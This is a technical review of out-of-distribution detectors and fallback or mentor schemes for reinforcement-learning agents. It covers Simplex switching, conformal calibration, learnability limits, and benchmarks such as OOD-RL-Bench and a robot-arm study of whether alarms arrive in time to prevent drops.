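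The Simplex architecture can use such a set to decide which controller runs the machine. Lui Sha and colleagues developed it in the 1990s so that engineers could try new control software on running equipment without having to trust it. At each step, the new controller proposes an action. If every possible next state lies in R, the machine carries out the action, and otherwise the fallback takes over. A machine that starts in R then never leaves it, because the check covers the new controller's actions and the definition of R covers the fallback's. This holds for any new controller, even a badly trained neural network or one that chooses actions at random.

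This switch does not depend on familiarity. It allows an arm to continue in an unfamiliar but recoverable state, and it interrupts even a very familiar movement that is about to leave R. The handover may still be unnecessary, since the learned policy might have turned back in time.

A car travelling towards an obstacle at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop if its fallback is to brake at 8 m/s². If the controller acts every 0.1 seconds and might accelerate at up to 3 m/s² in that time, the switch has to hand control to the fallback 27.8 metres from the obstacle. On ice, where the brakes achieve only 2 m/s², the same car needs 100 metres to stop. If the fallback takes over at 27.8 metres as planned, the car hits the obstacle at 17 metres per second.

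The guarantee is only as good as F and W. Engineers can include ice in W, but then the car has to hand over 105 metres from any obstacle, even on a dry road, and f rises. Hodge and colleagues similarly argue that safety claims for autonomous systems in general are conditional on the operational design domain, the set of operating conditions that engineers define in advance, and may not hold outside it.

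An OOD detector could in principle close this gap by detecting that the model no longer applies, but it would have to detect the ice more than 100 metres from the obstacle. A detector that relies on dynamics may have no evidence until the car brakes or skids. Replacing F with a learned dynamics model doesn't help much, because the learned model is least reliable in situations missing from its training data.

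The size of the calculation is another problem. A grid with just ten values for each of the robot arm's 25 numbers would have 10²⁵ cells, so engineers often use a simpler region that they can prove lies inside R. This is still safe but causes more handovers.

### Conformal calibration limits false alarms

Without a model of the dynamics, developers can still get a guarantee about false alarms. Conformal calibration, part of a family of methods that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, refines the percentile method of setting a threshold. The developers sort the scores of n ordinary cases that they kept out of the fitting, from lowest to highest, and choose the acceptable false-alarm rate, α. The threshold is the score in position

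$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 ordinary cases and an α of 5%, the threshold is the 95th score.

This works because a new ordinary case, if it is no different in kind from the other 99, is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when the scores are ranked together. It sets off an alarm only if it ranks in the top five, so the probability of a false alarm is 5%. The scores don't have to follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution.

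The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the developers might have collected. With 99 cases, the rate for any one set has a standard deviation of about two percentage points, so an unlucky team could end up with 9%. With 999 cases, the standard deviation falls to about 0.7 points.

More importantly, the guarantee covers only ordinary cases. Conformal calibration can limit the false-alarm rate f, but it does not ensure any particular detection rate d. A detector that gave every state a random score would satisfy the guarantee while catching only 5% of shifts.

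The proof assumes exchangeability, which means the cases would be just as probable in any other order. The steps of an episode don't have this property, because the arm reaches, grips, lifts and carries in that order. Suppose a joint warms up during operation and the detector's score rises slightly with every step. If developers calibrate on the first 99 steps with an α of 1%, the threshold is the highest score so far. The score at step 100 is then certain to exceed it, instead of having a 1% chance of doing so.

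Taking one random step from each of many episodes would restore exchangeability, but only for a single random step of a new episode, and the safeguard checks every step. A better solution is to calibrate on the highest score of each episode, much as DEXTER+C does with its sums. If the starting positions are independent draws and the policy is frozen, whole episodes are exchangeable. With the 95th smallest of 99 such maxima as the threshold, at most 5% of new ordinary episodes will contain any false alarm. This guarantee still holds with the handover, because the learned policy controls the arm until the first alarm, just as it did during calibration.

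This limit on false alarms requires a higher threshold and many episodes. Limiting false alarms to one ordinary episode in 1,000 takes at least 999 ordinary episodes. The limit applies only to episodes without shift, whereas f also includes handovers in shifted episodes that the policy would have managed.

### A claimed guarantee for detection

A guarantee about d would be far more valuable. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, claim one for the detection of shifted transitions. They call a transition out of distribution if its probability in deployment differs from its probability in training. They want this to cover both states that the agent rarely visited and environments that have changed since training. Their working condition compares the actual next state, s₂, with the one that training would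 lead the detector to expect after state s₁:

$$\Pr\Big( \mathbb{E}_{T_{\text{train}}}[\,s \mid s_1, \pi(s_1)\,] \neq s_2 \Big) > \delta$$

Here T_train stands for the transition probabilities in training and δ for the tolerance. The reference is the expected state, so that very random transitions also count as out of distribution.

This condition can label familiar outcomes as out of distribution. Suppose a robot arm tosses boxes that land 10 cm to the left or right of a mark with equal probability. The expected landing point is the mark, where no box ever lands, so every toss counts as out of distribution, even if the training data contain thousands of identical ones. With continuous measurements, the next state almost never equals the expected one exactly, so the condition can't be used directly as a test. The detector uses a reconstruction error instead.

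Prashant and colleagues' detector consists of five conditional variational autoencoders, each of which reconstructs the next state given the previous state. They record the errors of all five networks on M ordinary transitions and set the threshold at the δ-quantile of the resulting 5M errors. The detector raises an alarm if all five errors for a new transition are at or above the threshold. According to the paper, this guarantees a true-positive rate of 1 − δ.

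Suppose δ is 5% and there is just one network. Then only 5% of ordinary transitions produce errors below the threshold. The calibration data contain no shifted transitions, so any conclusion about shifts requires assuming that shifted transitions produce errors at least as large as ordinary ones do. Under that assumption, the detector catches at least 95% of shifted transitions, but it also flags 95% of ordinary ones. An alarm that went off at random 95% of the time would provide the same guarantee.

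With five networks, the detector raises an alarm only when all five errors reach the threshold. It therefore flags between 75% and 95% of ordinary transitions, depending on how closely the networks' errors agree. The assumption about larger errors guarantees detection of only 75% of shifted transitions, not the promised 95%. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-positive rate, and they use several networks to reduce false positives. But even if only 75% of ordinary steps set off an alarm, nearly every episode switches to the fallback policy after a step or two, so developers might as well install that policy alone.

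The scores are more useful than the guarantee. Prashant and colleagues ran 2,000 episodes in each of four simulated tasks. Half the episodes were unchanged, and the rest had random disturbances to the actions or altered settings such as gravity. For these changes, their detector reached an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.81. It scored higher in all four tasks than PEDM, which uses prediction error, and DEXTER, which uses patterns over ten steps, though DEXTER was better at detecting disturbed actions in three of them. These figures don't depend on a threshold, so they don't test whether the guaranteed detection rate holds at a chosen δ.

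### No detector works for every shift

A cleverer proof could not make up for the missing assumption about shifted data. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends a 2022 conference paper on whether a detector can learn to recognize shifted data from ordinary data alone. It covers classifiers and independent samples, an easier setting than an agent's trajectory. It defines detection as learnable if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector as its training data grow, for every combination of ordinary and shifted data under consideration.

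No algorithm trained only on ordinary data can learn the best detection rule for every possible combination of ordinary and out-of-distribution data. Suppose that ordinary readings from a sensor are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that half of all readings in deployment come from a fault. If the faulty readings all lie between 0 and 0.1, the best rule is to flag that range, but if they all lie between 0.9 and 1, the best rule is to flag that range instead. The ordinary data are the same in both cases, so an algorithm cannot use them to determine which rule is best.

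The heavy box on the table is another case of overlap. A detector that uses only single states cannot distinguish it from a normal box, however much data it has.

Fang and colleagues find that ruling out overlap does not by itself make detection learnable. For detectors built from fully connected neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Every digital sensor technically meets this condition, but the result gives little practical assurance because it assumes unlimited data. Even 25 numbers of 32 bits each allow 2⁸⁰⁰ different states, and real data could never cover more than a tiny part of them.

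Results for narrower settings are more encouraging. Fang and colleagues give an exact condition for learnability when the number of possible ordinary distributions is finite. They also conclude that detection is learnable for images that differ clearly in both content and style from the training images. They recommend designing different algorithms for different situations rather than expecting a universal one.

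*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) argues that earlier theory is too pessimistic. It distinguishes uniform learnability, where one amount of data must be enough for every case, from non-uniform learnability, where the amount may differ between cases. Several negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform requirement, and for every learnable case the paper gives an algorithm and analyzes how much data it needs. A developer who doesn't know which case applies may still be unable to tell when there is enough data.

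### Asking a mentor when unsure

Another branch of theory replaces the fallback policy with a mentor, such as a human supervisor, whom the agent can consult before it acts. The agent continues to learn and should need less help over time. Learning by trial and error alone cannot be safe when mistakes can be permanent. Suppose an agent must choose between two buttons it knows nothing about, one of which brings high reward forever and the other none. It has no basis for choosing and cannot undo the wrong choice.

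Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an agent can avoid such traps with limited help from an advisor. The proof assumes that the agent starts with a finite list of N hypotheses about the environment and the advisor, one of which is true, and that there are finitely many states and actions. It also assumes that the advisor never takes an action that destroys long-term value and, in every state, takes an optimal action with at least some small probability ε. The agent takes an action by itself only if every hypothesis still under consideration gives the advisor some chance of taking that action. If the true hypothesis is still under consideration, the action is safe, because the advisor never takes one that leads into a trap.

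Kosoy measures the result by regret, the reward that the agent loses compared with an optimal policy. If γ is the discount factor, the agent effectively plans over about 1/(1−γ) steps. Normalised regret is at most of the order of

$$(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$$

and the number of delegations grows only as (1−γ)^(−1/4). If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on normalised regret falls to a tenth, and the number of requests for help rises about tenfold. The list of hypotheses is the weak point. Going from 10 hypotheses to 100 raises the regret bound more than thirtyfold, and a list of 100 possible worlds is still very short for a robot outside a laboratory.

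*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows an infinite list of world models, as long as the list is countable. The agent gives each model a probability and updates it as evidence comes in. At each step, it takes the most probable models that together hold a share β of the probability, such as 95%, and plans for the worst case among them. It defers to its mentor when the mentor's way of acting might bring much more reward, or when every option has a worst-case value of zero. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as its mentor, and the probability that it defers approaches zero.

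The safety theorem concerns an event E that has never happened, such as an explosion. The designers don't have to be able to describe the event. The probability that the agent never causes it for the first time by its own action is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

where w(μ) is the initial probability of the true model, μ. The proof uses a gloomy twin of the true model, which makes identical predictions until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The constant c_E is the twin's initial probability divided by that of the true model. Until E happens, no evidence can count against the twin any more than against the truth. While the twin is among the models that the agent considers, causing E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or defers.

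The theorem assumes that the true model and its twin are both on the list, that a program can recognise E within certain limits on time and memory, and that real rewards never fall to zero. The bound can also require a β very close to 1. If the twin starts with a probability of one in a million, 99% safety requires a β of at least 0.99999999. A long initial period under the mentor's control would help by raising the probability of the true model. The protection ends if the mentor causes E even once. Cohen and Hutter's agent is also idealised, and no computer could run it except with very simple models.

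Neither of these agents measures how far a state is from its experience. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, bring distance in through an assumption they call local generalisation. Let μ(s, a) now be the probability of avoiding catastrophe after action a in state s, and let π^m be the mentor's policy. For any two states s and s′,

$$\big|\mu(s, \pi^m(s)) - \mu(s, \pi^m(s'))\big| \le L\,\lVert s - s' \rVert$$

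In other words, using the mentor's advice for a similar state costs little, and the possible cost grows in proportion to the distance.

This assumption is not enough. If the share of steps on which the agent asks for help shrinks towards zero, the worst-case probability of catastrophe approaches 100%, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the states into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so that advice about one section is no help in the next. Suppose L is 1 and there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 requests for help. The agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. A wrong guess adds at most a 0.005% chance of catastrophe, and half that on average, but over a million steps the chance of survival drops to about 0.001%.

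A positive result requires the mentor's policy to come from a known class that is simple enough to learn. In one version, the class has a finite VC dimension (a standard measure of how flexibly its policies can assign actions to states) and the states are not too concentrated in small regions. The agent runs an ordinary learning algorithm but asks for help if the current state is too far from every state in which the mentor has recommended the proposed action. The learning algorithm keeps wrong actions rare, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. With enough time, the total additional risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor and the share of steps that need help both approach zero.

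Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward, in environments with infinitely many states and no resets. The distance limit in their algorithm is

$$\varepsilon = T^{-1/(n+1)}$$

for T steps and states with n measurements. Leaving out constants and logarithms, both the total regret compared with the mentor and the number of requests for help grow no faster than

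$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$$

Since the exponent is below 1, both become negligible per step in the long run. With one measurement per state, the exponent is 0.75, and a run has to be 16 times longer to halve the bound on the share of steps that need help. With 25 measurements, as for the robot arm, the exponent is 0.98, and the run has to be about 4.5 quadrillion times longer. Plaut and colleagues describe the bounds as "only barely sublinear" for large n. They expect initial data to improve the bounds considerably, because the agent would no longer have to explore the whole space by asking for help.

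Under the break-even condition, the mentor is a very good fallback. The mentor helps before the agent acts, and needless questions waste time but add no harm beyond what the mentor would cause anyway. A human who has to take over a moving car without warning is a much worse fallback.

The theorem also assumes that the detector works. Plaut and colleagues compare their need for exact distances to requiring a perfect OOD detector, which they call a major open problem. They further assume that the agent can observe the complete state, but the robot arm cannot observe the weight of its box, so it would have no reason to ask for help before touching a heavy one.

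## Benchmarks that measure detection alone

Many experiments on these detectors measure only detection. Researchers run a trained policy, change something at a known point and measure how well the detector's scores separate shifted steps from normal ones. No fallback policy takes over, and the researchers don't count collisions or dropped boxes. They can easily test many detectors on the same recordings this way, but they don't measure most of what the break-even condition requires.

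### Early benchmarks, 2021 to 2024

In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) changed the physics of two simple control tasks, CartPole and Pendulum, and corrupted the images in the video game Pong. In CartPole, for example, they set gravity or the length of the pole to between a tenth and ten times its usual value. They tested an ensemble and two methods that randomly switch off parts of a single network and measure how much its output varies.

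Their best result was an AUROC of 0.993, which the ensemble reached in one of five trials with a pole four times the usual length. The mean of those trials was 0.883. One single-network method ranged from 0.693 to 0.992 across five trials with the same change in gravity. In Pendulum, the ensemble never scored above 0.619. Stronger shifts weren't always easier to detect. As the motion blur in Pong increased over three levels, the ensemble's best AUROC fell from 0.910 to 0.841.

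The choice of test cases matters even more for safety. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro first looked for altered versions of each task in which the trained policy failed, and then tested the detectors on those versions. Every unfamiliar version in the test was therefore also a harmful one, and a detector's score would not have dropped if it had also flagged every shift the policy could handle.

Mohamad Danesh and Alan Fern published a broader benchmark in the same year. Nasvytis and colleagues describe it as covering seven standard tasks with different kinds of noise in the observations. It came with a detector that predicts several future states from the whole history of an episode and compares them with what happens. Haider and colleagues objected that sensor noise leaves the environment's dynamics unchanged. Their 2023 benchmark altered the dynamics instead, starting at a random step in each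 episode. They counted only severe disturbances as out of distribution, since a policy should be able to handle minor ones. According to Nasvytis and colleagues, Haider and colleagues' detector, PEDM, performed best in almost all of the new tests and tied with Danesh and Fern's detector on the older ones.

PEDM's lead did not extend to noise correlated over time. In the 2024 tests by Nasvytis and colleagues, PEDM's AUROC averaged only 0.59 when the noise affected the observations and 0.57 when it affected the dynamics. The main exception was Reacher, a simulated robot arm, where PEDM averaged 0.84 when each observation error resembled the previous one. DEXTER had the highest AUROC in 30 of 32 settings, though it also came close to chance when that type of noise affected Reacher's dynamics.

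On the older disturbances, PEDM usually did better than DEXTER when the change was severe and worse when it was minor. The detector with the higher AUROC did not always raise the alarm sooner. When a severe external force acted on the Reacher arm, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.98 and DEXTER only 0.69. But when both detectors used an alarm rule that added up scores over time, DEXTER's alarm came after 55 steps on average and PEDM's after about 201, nearly the whole episode.

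### Nine faults in a lunar lander

OOD-RL-Bench (Mittag and colleagues, July 2026) examines this gap more systematically. Its demonstration uses LunarLander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land by firing one of three engines, or none, at each step. The state consists of eight numbers: two each for position and velocity, one each for tilt and rate of rotation, and two for whether each leg is touching the ground. All results come from a single trained policy. The team fitted eight detectors to 30 normal flights and tested them on 20 flights for each of nine faults. Every fault began at step 166 of 500, leaving 334 steps to detect it.

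For five of the faults, the policy completes a normal flight and a program then alters the recorded observations, for example by adding noise or setting some readings to zero. The other four, such as a stuck engine command, occur during the flight, so the policy has to fly with them.

### Separating the fault from the clock

The 2023 and 2024 benchmarks compared the steps after a disturbance with earlier steps of the same episode. This comparison is misleading if a detector's scores change during a normal episode. Suppose a detector's score is 1 at step 100 and 3 at step 300 of every normal flight, perhaps because the craft is close to the ground by step 300. If a fault begins at step 166 and has no effect on the score, a faulty flight produces the same scores. Comparing step 300 with step 100 then gives a perfect AUROC of 1, although the detector has not responded to the fault.

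Mittag and colleagues therefore use a matched-time comparison, which pairs each faulty flight with a normal flight that has the same random seed and compares the two at the same step. In the example, this compares a 3 with a 3. The tie counts as half, so the AUROC drops to 0.5.

One detector in the benchmark measures how quickly a trajectory diverges from the most similar one on record. Its AUROC was 0.90 under the older comparison but 0.54 with matched times. PEDM's AUROC fell much less, from 0.94 to 0.87. The first detector also reached 0.81 on flights without any fault when the steps from 166 onwards were labelled as faulty.

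The bias can also lower a detector's score. Haider and colleagues reported results for disturbances that changed the policy's reward by at most 1%. A detector that didn't respond to these disturbances should have an AUROC of 0.5, but one that fitted a Gaussian distribution scored 0.27 in CartPole and 0.23 in Pusher. The likely cause is the short movement at the start of each episode, which density-based detectors rate as anomalous and which usually comes before the disturbance. AUROCs from 2023 and 2024 may therefore be too high or too low, and they aren't directly comparable with matched-time figures.

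In the laboratory, matching a faulty flight with a normal one isolates the effect of the fault, but a deployed detector has no matching normal flight for comparison. Its threshold has to work at every stage of the flight unless the detector corrects for the normal pattern over time, as ACTI-Forward does.

### The best-ranked detector raised its alarms last

The table gives averages over all nine faults. AUROC and FPR95 use the matched-time comparison. The delay uses each detector's own alarm threshold and counts a missing alarm as 334 steps.

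| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 67% | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74% | 109 |
| Trajectory divergence | 0.539 | 74% | 262 |
| Cumulative sum | 0.495 | 81% | 146 |

PEDM was the best at ranking faulty steps above normal ones, as measured by AUROC, but it had the longest average delay, at 272 steps. That average could mean that about four in five alarms never came and the rest came immediately, or that nearly all of them came very late. The detector with the second-best AUROC, which computes simple statistics over a sliding window, scored almost the same as PEDM and had an average delay of 49 steps.

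Mittag and colleagues attribute PEDM's delay to its threshold. Most of the detectors set their threshold at a high percentile of their normal scores, but PEDM set its threshold at the highest score in a set of normal flights, which a single unusual step can determine. Suppose 99 out of 100 normal steps have a prediction error of 1, and one, at touchdown, has an error of 12. After a fault, every step has an error of 5. A faulty step has a higher error than a normal one 99% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.99. But with the threshold at 12, the alarm never sounds. A threshold of 2 would catch the fault on its first step and flag 1% of normal steps.

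AUROC cannot reveal this problem because it doesn't depend on a threshold. The results for individual faults show where the problem was worst:

| Fault | Type | Best detector by AUROC | AUROC | Its delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in readings | Edit | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Readings drop to zero | Edit | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled over time | Edit | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0 |
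| Readings offset and more variable | Edit | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0 |
| Readings arrive late | Edit | PEDM | 0.697 | 323 |
| Engine command stuck | Live | Kernel density | 0.919 | 45 |
| All movements amplified | Live | PEDM | 0.927 | 297 |
| Amplification builds up slowly | Live | PEDM | 0.869 | 326 |
| Movements amplified only when the main engine fires | Live | PEDM | 0.636 | 334 |

Corrupted readings were easy to detect, and the best detectors detected them within one step. Changes in the physics were harder to detect. For the last fault in the table, PEDM had the best AUROC but didn't raise an alarm in time to count in any of the 20 flights. When all movements were amplified, time-series features would have been the better choice in practice, because their AUROC of 0.899 was slightly below PEDM's but their average delay was 27 steps instead of 297.

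Detection also depends on the size of the change. PEDM scored the 0.927 in the table when each movement was amplified by 120%, but only 0.608, with an FPR95 of about 70%, when the amplification was 15%.

The kernel density detector did well on the stuck engine command, although it uses only the state and has no information about which engine fired. Mittag and colleagues explain that the fault soon carried the craft into unusual states. The detector therefore responded to the consequences of the fault, and some machines may already be damaged by the time such consequences appear.

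### More environments, fewer usable faults

One policy in one environment is a narrow basis for ranking detectors. Later in 2026, Mittag and colleagues tested fifteen detectors in six simulated environments: LunarLander, Acrobot (a swinging two-link arm), three walking or running robots, and a small version of the video game Breakout. They trained ten policies per environment and refitted the detectors for each policy. Their statistical analysis counts each policy as one observation, because episodes run with the same policy reflect the same learned behavior and so are not independent.

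They also selected the faults before running any detector. For each of the 54 combinations of fault and environment, they checked whether raising the severity setting changed the data more, in at least five distinct steps. Fifteen combinations failed this or another check. In some, the effect shrank as the severity rose, and in others the simulation became unstable. Only four faults qualified in all six environments: noise, readings that drop to zero, offset readings, and stuck actuators. The first three are edits to recorded observations. The plan had required at least six faults, but the team lowered the minimum to four after seeing which ones qualified and before testing any detectors.

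On these four faults, the new detector ACTI had the highest average AUROC, 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM. ACTI's lead was largest for the weakest version of each fault (0.923 against 0.827) and shrank to between 0.01 and 0.02 for the strongest.

ACTI's backward-predicting network doesn't seem to explain this lead. ACTI-Forward, which omits that network, raised alarms about two steps earlier. Its AUROC was also 0.002 higher, but that difference was not statistically significant. The improvement came from simpler parts of the design. At medium severity, averaging the score over 20 steps raised ACTI's AUROC by 0.040, and correcting for the normal score at each time step added 0.009. ACTI's lead over PEDM was 0.041, so averaging may account for much of it, but the benchmark didn't test PEDM with the same averaging.

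The time-of-episode problem also appeared here. When the team labelled the later part of entirely normal runs as shifted, eight of the fifteen detectors, including PEDM and ACTI, seemed to detect the shift. This problem can distort conclusions. In an early trial with a single policy and the older comparison within episodes, giving the detector information about actions seemed to raise AUROC by 0.09, but the gain was 0.01 with matched times and ten policies per environment.

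The rise in PEDM's average from 0.874 in July to 0.917 in the later study isn't evidence of progress. Three of the four common faults were among the easiest in the July benchmark, while the two hardest, late readings and amplification tied to one action, did not qualify in four of the six environments. Where they did qualify, they mostly remained hard. ACTI reached only about 0.68 for late readings in LunarLander and Breakout, and no detector exceeded 0.65 for the action-dependent amplification in Acrobot. In Breakout, however, ACTI reached 0.89 for that amplification, while PEDM reached 0.60.

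### Fast alarms and false alarms

The later study set PEDM's threshold at the 95th percentile of its normal scores instead of the maximum. PEDM's average delay was 12.5 steps, compared with 272 in July. This is not a controlled comparison, because the faults and most of the environments differ. But in July PEDM took at least 115 steps on average to detect each of the nine faults, even the easy ones, so easier faults can't fully explain the shorter delay, and the lower threshold probably accounts for much of the difference.

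At the lower threshold, about 5% of normal steps set off an alarm, which makes short delays hard to interpret. An alarm that sounded at random on 5% of steps would first sound an average of 19 steps after a fault began, without detecting anything. Ten of the fifteen detectors in the study took longer than that. They aren't necessarily worse than a random alarm, because detectors' false alarms tend to come in clusters with long gaps between them. A delay of 30 or 40 steps is hard to judge without knowing how long the detector would have taken to raise a false alarm in a normal run.

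In the July results, when movements were amplified only while the main engine fired, the cumulative sum had the shortest average delay of all eight detectors, 146 steps. But its AUROC for that fault was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, so its alarms were very unlikely to be a response to the fault.

Limiting false alarms per episode instead of per step may lengthen the detection delay. In the later study, DEXTER had an average delay of 46 steps with a threshold for single steps, while DEXTER+C, with a threshold for whole episodes, took 132 steps. The two versions also differ in other ways, so the false-alarm limit may not account for all of the increase.

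ACTI had the shortest delay, 11 steps, at the same 5% rate. It also had the lowest FPR95, 12.8%, or about 128 flagged steps in a normal episode of 1,000.

### Altered recordings cannot crash the lander

These benchmarks can show which changes are detectable in the data, how large a change must be to be detected, and how soon a given threshold detects it. The results help rule out unsuitable detectors. For example, a detector that can't distinguish late readings from on-time ones can't safeguard an agent against late readings, whatever the fallback policy.

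These benchmarks cannot establish whether the safeguard prevents harm. In the edited recordings, this is because the policy chose its actions from the original, correct observations. If the altitude reading is corrupted after the flight, the recorded lander still descends exactly as it did before the edit. With a real sensor fault, the policy would react to the false altitude, and the craft might then enter states that are easier to detect or crash before the alarm.

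The live faults affect the flight, but a detector's score doesn't depend on whether the flight ends badly. The later study defines severity as how much a fault changes the data, for example how far the states depart from those of the normal run. The weakest version of a stuck actuator may therefore be harmless in one environment and disastrous in another, yet a detector gets the same credit for flagging it in either. An alarm counts as false only if there was no fault, so flagging a fault that the policy would have handled still counts as correct.

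These studies provide some evidence about two parts of the break-even condition, detection and false alarms. They don't measure how often hazards occur, whether a fallback could still prevent the harm, or how dangerous a needless handover is. Mittag and colleagues say that alarms cannot guarantee safety and warn that too many false ones may teach operators to ignore the alarms. Two detectors with the same AUROC and delay could even have opposite effects on safety, if one mostly catches the shifts that lead to crashes and the other mostly interrupts flights that would have landed safely.

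## Whether alarms arrive in time to prevent harm

Haider and colleagues tested on their simulated robot arm whether alarms come early enough to prevent an accident. When they published in 2024, they knew of no other work on how OOD detectors affect the safety of reinforcement-learning agents. They ran the frozen policy for 100 episodes in normal conditions and 100 under each of five changes. They counted an episode as critical if it included a drop from more than 10 cm.

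| Change | Delivered | Dropped | Drops that stopping could have prevented | Average warning needed, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0 | – | – |
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 14 | 52 | 51 | 12.6 |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 82 | 30 | 30 | 18.9 |
| Sphere instead of a box | 56 | 36 | 32 | 16.3 |
| Box starts near the table's edge | 89 | 12 | 11 | 9.9 |
| Box slides at 0.25 m/s | 44 | 68 | 27 | 20.2 |

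The 500 changed episodes included 198 with a drop and 302 without one. A drop did not always mean the task failed. Of the 100 episodes with the heavy box, 82 included a delivery and 30 included a drop, so at least 12 included both.

### Similar AUROCs, different warning times

The study compared three detectors: nearest neighbours on single states, the prediction error of an LSTM (a neural network with memory) over the next several states, and PEDM.

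The three performed almost equally well at telling changed episodes from normal ones, with average AUROCs of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.90. All three scored at least 0.95 on the large box, the sphere and the sliding box, and between 0.73 and 0.83 on the heavy box and the unusual starting positions. These figures don't show whether an alarm would have come before the drop.

To find out, Haider and colleagues applied their threshold, which passes 99% of ordinary steps. A step is familiar if its similarity to the ordinary data is above the threshold, and out of distribution otherwise. (The formula printed in the paper has the inequality the wrong way round.) They then measured the buffer time

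$$t_b = t_c - t_d$$

where t_c is the step at which the critical event happens and t_d is the step at which the detector raises the alarm. A negative buffer time means that the box had already fallen.

In the sphere episodes, the nearest-neighbour detector and the LSTM often raised the alarm only after the drop, although their AUROCs were 0.97 and 0.98. PEDM, also at 0.98, did better. One likely reason for the mismatch is that the AUROC calculation labels every step of a changed episode as shifted, including those after the drop. Flagging a sphere that is already on the floor therefore raises the score, even though the warning comes too late to help. For boxes that started near the edge of the table, the nearest-neighbour detector gave the most advance warning, because the odd position is visible from the first step.

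### How much warning is enough?

An alarm one step before a drop has a positive buffer time but may still be useless. Haider and colleagues therefore looked for the last moment when the fallback, stopping every motor, could still have prevented each drop. Because the simulation is deterministic, they could replay an episode exactly from the same initial conditions. They let the policy run until one step before the drop and then stopped the arm. If the box still fell, they replayed the episode and stopped the arm one step earlier, repeating this until a stop prevented the drop or they reached the start of the episode.

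The following episode is invented, but its numbers are typical of the heavy box. The arm drops the box at step 40. In the replays, stopping at step 39 doesn't help, and neither does stopping at any step back to 22, because by then the arm has lifted the box too high with a grip that is already slipping. Stopping at step 21 leaves the box close to the table, and no critical drop follows. The required warning is therefore 19 steps. Three possible alarms would count as follows:

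| First alarm | Buffer time | Before the drop? | In time to prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 18 | 22 steps | Yes | Yes |
| Step 25 | 15 steps | Yes | No |
| Step 43 | −3 steps | No | No |

In the real data, stopping the arm could have prevented 151 of the 198 drops. Most of the other 47 involved the sliding box, where stopping could have prevented only 27 of 68 drops. The paper gives no reason for this, but a motionless arm cannot keep a box from sliding off a table.

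### Timely alarms and needless ones

Haider and colleagues graded the detectors again, using the last moment at which each drop could still be prevented as the deadline. They counted an alarm in a critical episode as a true positive only if it met this deadline, and an alarm in an episode without a drop as a false positive.

| Change | Timely: nearest neighbour | Timely: LSTM | Timely: PEDM | False: nearest neighbour | False: LSTM | False: PEDM |
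|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large box | 83% | 94% | 98% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| Heavy box | 10% | 13% | 43% | 40% | 54% | 56% |
| Sphere | 58% | 69% | 81% | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| Near the edge | 92% | 67% | 75% | 86% | 70% | 52% |
| Sliding box | 18% | 32% | 29% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 52% | 55% | 65% | 85% | 84% | 81% |

All three detectors interrupted a larger share of harmless episodes than the share of critical episodes they stopped in time to prevent harm. The two rates aren't directly comparable, so this doesn't show that the detectors are worse than guessing. An alarm at any step of a harmless episode counts against the detector, but an alarm in a critical episode has to come while the harm can still be prevented. The percentages also match whole numbers of episodes only if the denominator is all the critical episodes, so drops that stopping could never have prevented count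 as misses.

PEDM's rates amount to timely alarms for 122 of the 198 drops. Stopping could not have prevented 47 of the other 76. The remaining 29 were preventable, but PEDM's alarm came too late or not at all. The heavy box accounts for 17 of those 29. Stopping could have prevented all 30 of its drops, but PEDM raised the alarm in time for only 13, so a better detector would help there. With the sliding box, PEDM raised the alarm in time for 20 of the 27 preventable drops. Stopping could not have prevented the other 41, which would need a fallback that does more than stand still.

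The nearest-neighbour detector hardly responded to the heavy box. It flagged 40% of the harmless heavy-box episodes. Judging by the rewards, an episode lasts about 50 steps, so if each ordinary step had an independent 1% chance of setting off an alarm, about 39% of such episodes would contain at least one.

The false-positive rates are high for a different reason. They cover only the changed conditions, so an alarm counts as false when no harm follows, even if it correctly detected a change. A perfect novelty detector that raised the alarm at the first step of every changed episode would have an AUROC of 1 for telling changed episodes from normal ones. On the paper's counting, it would also be in time for every preventable drop, an average of 84% across the five changes. But it would interrupt all 302 harmless episodes. Making these detectors better at recognising change would therefore push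 their false-positive rate up to 100%. Haider and colleagues conclude that OOD detection is very sensitive but not very specific to danger.

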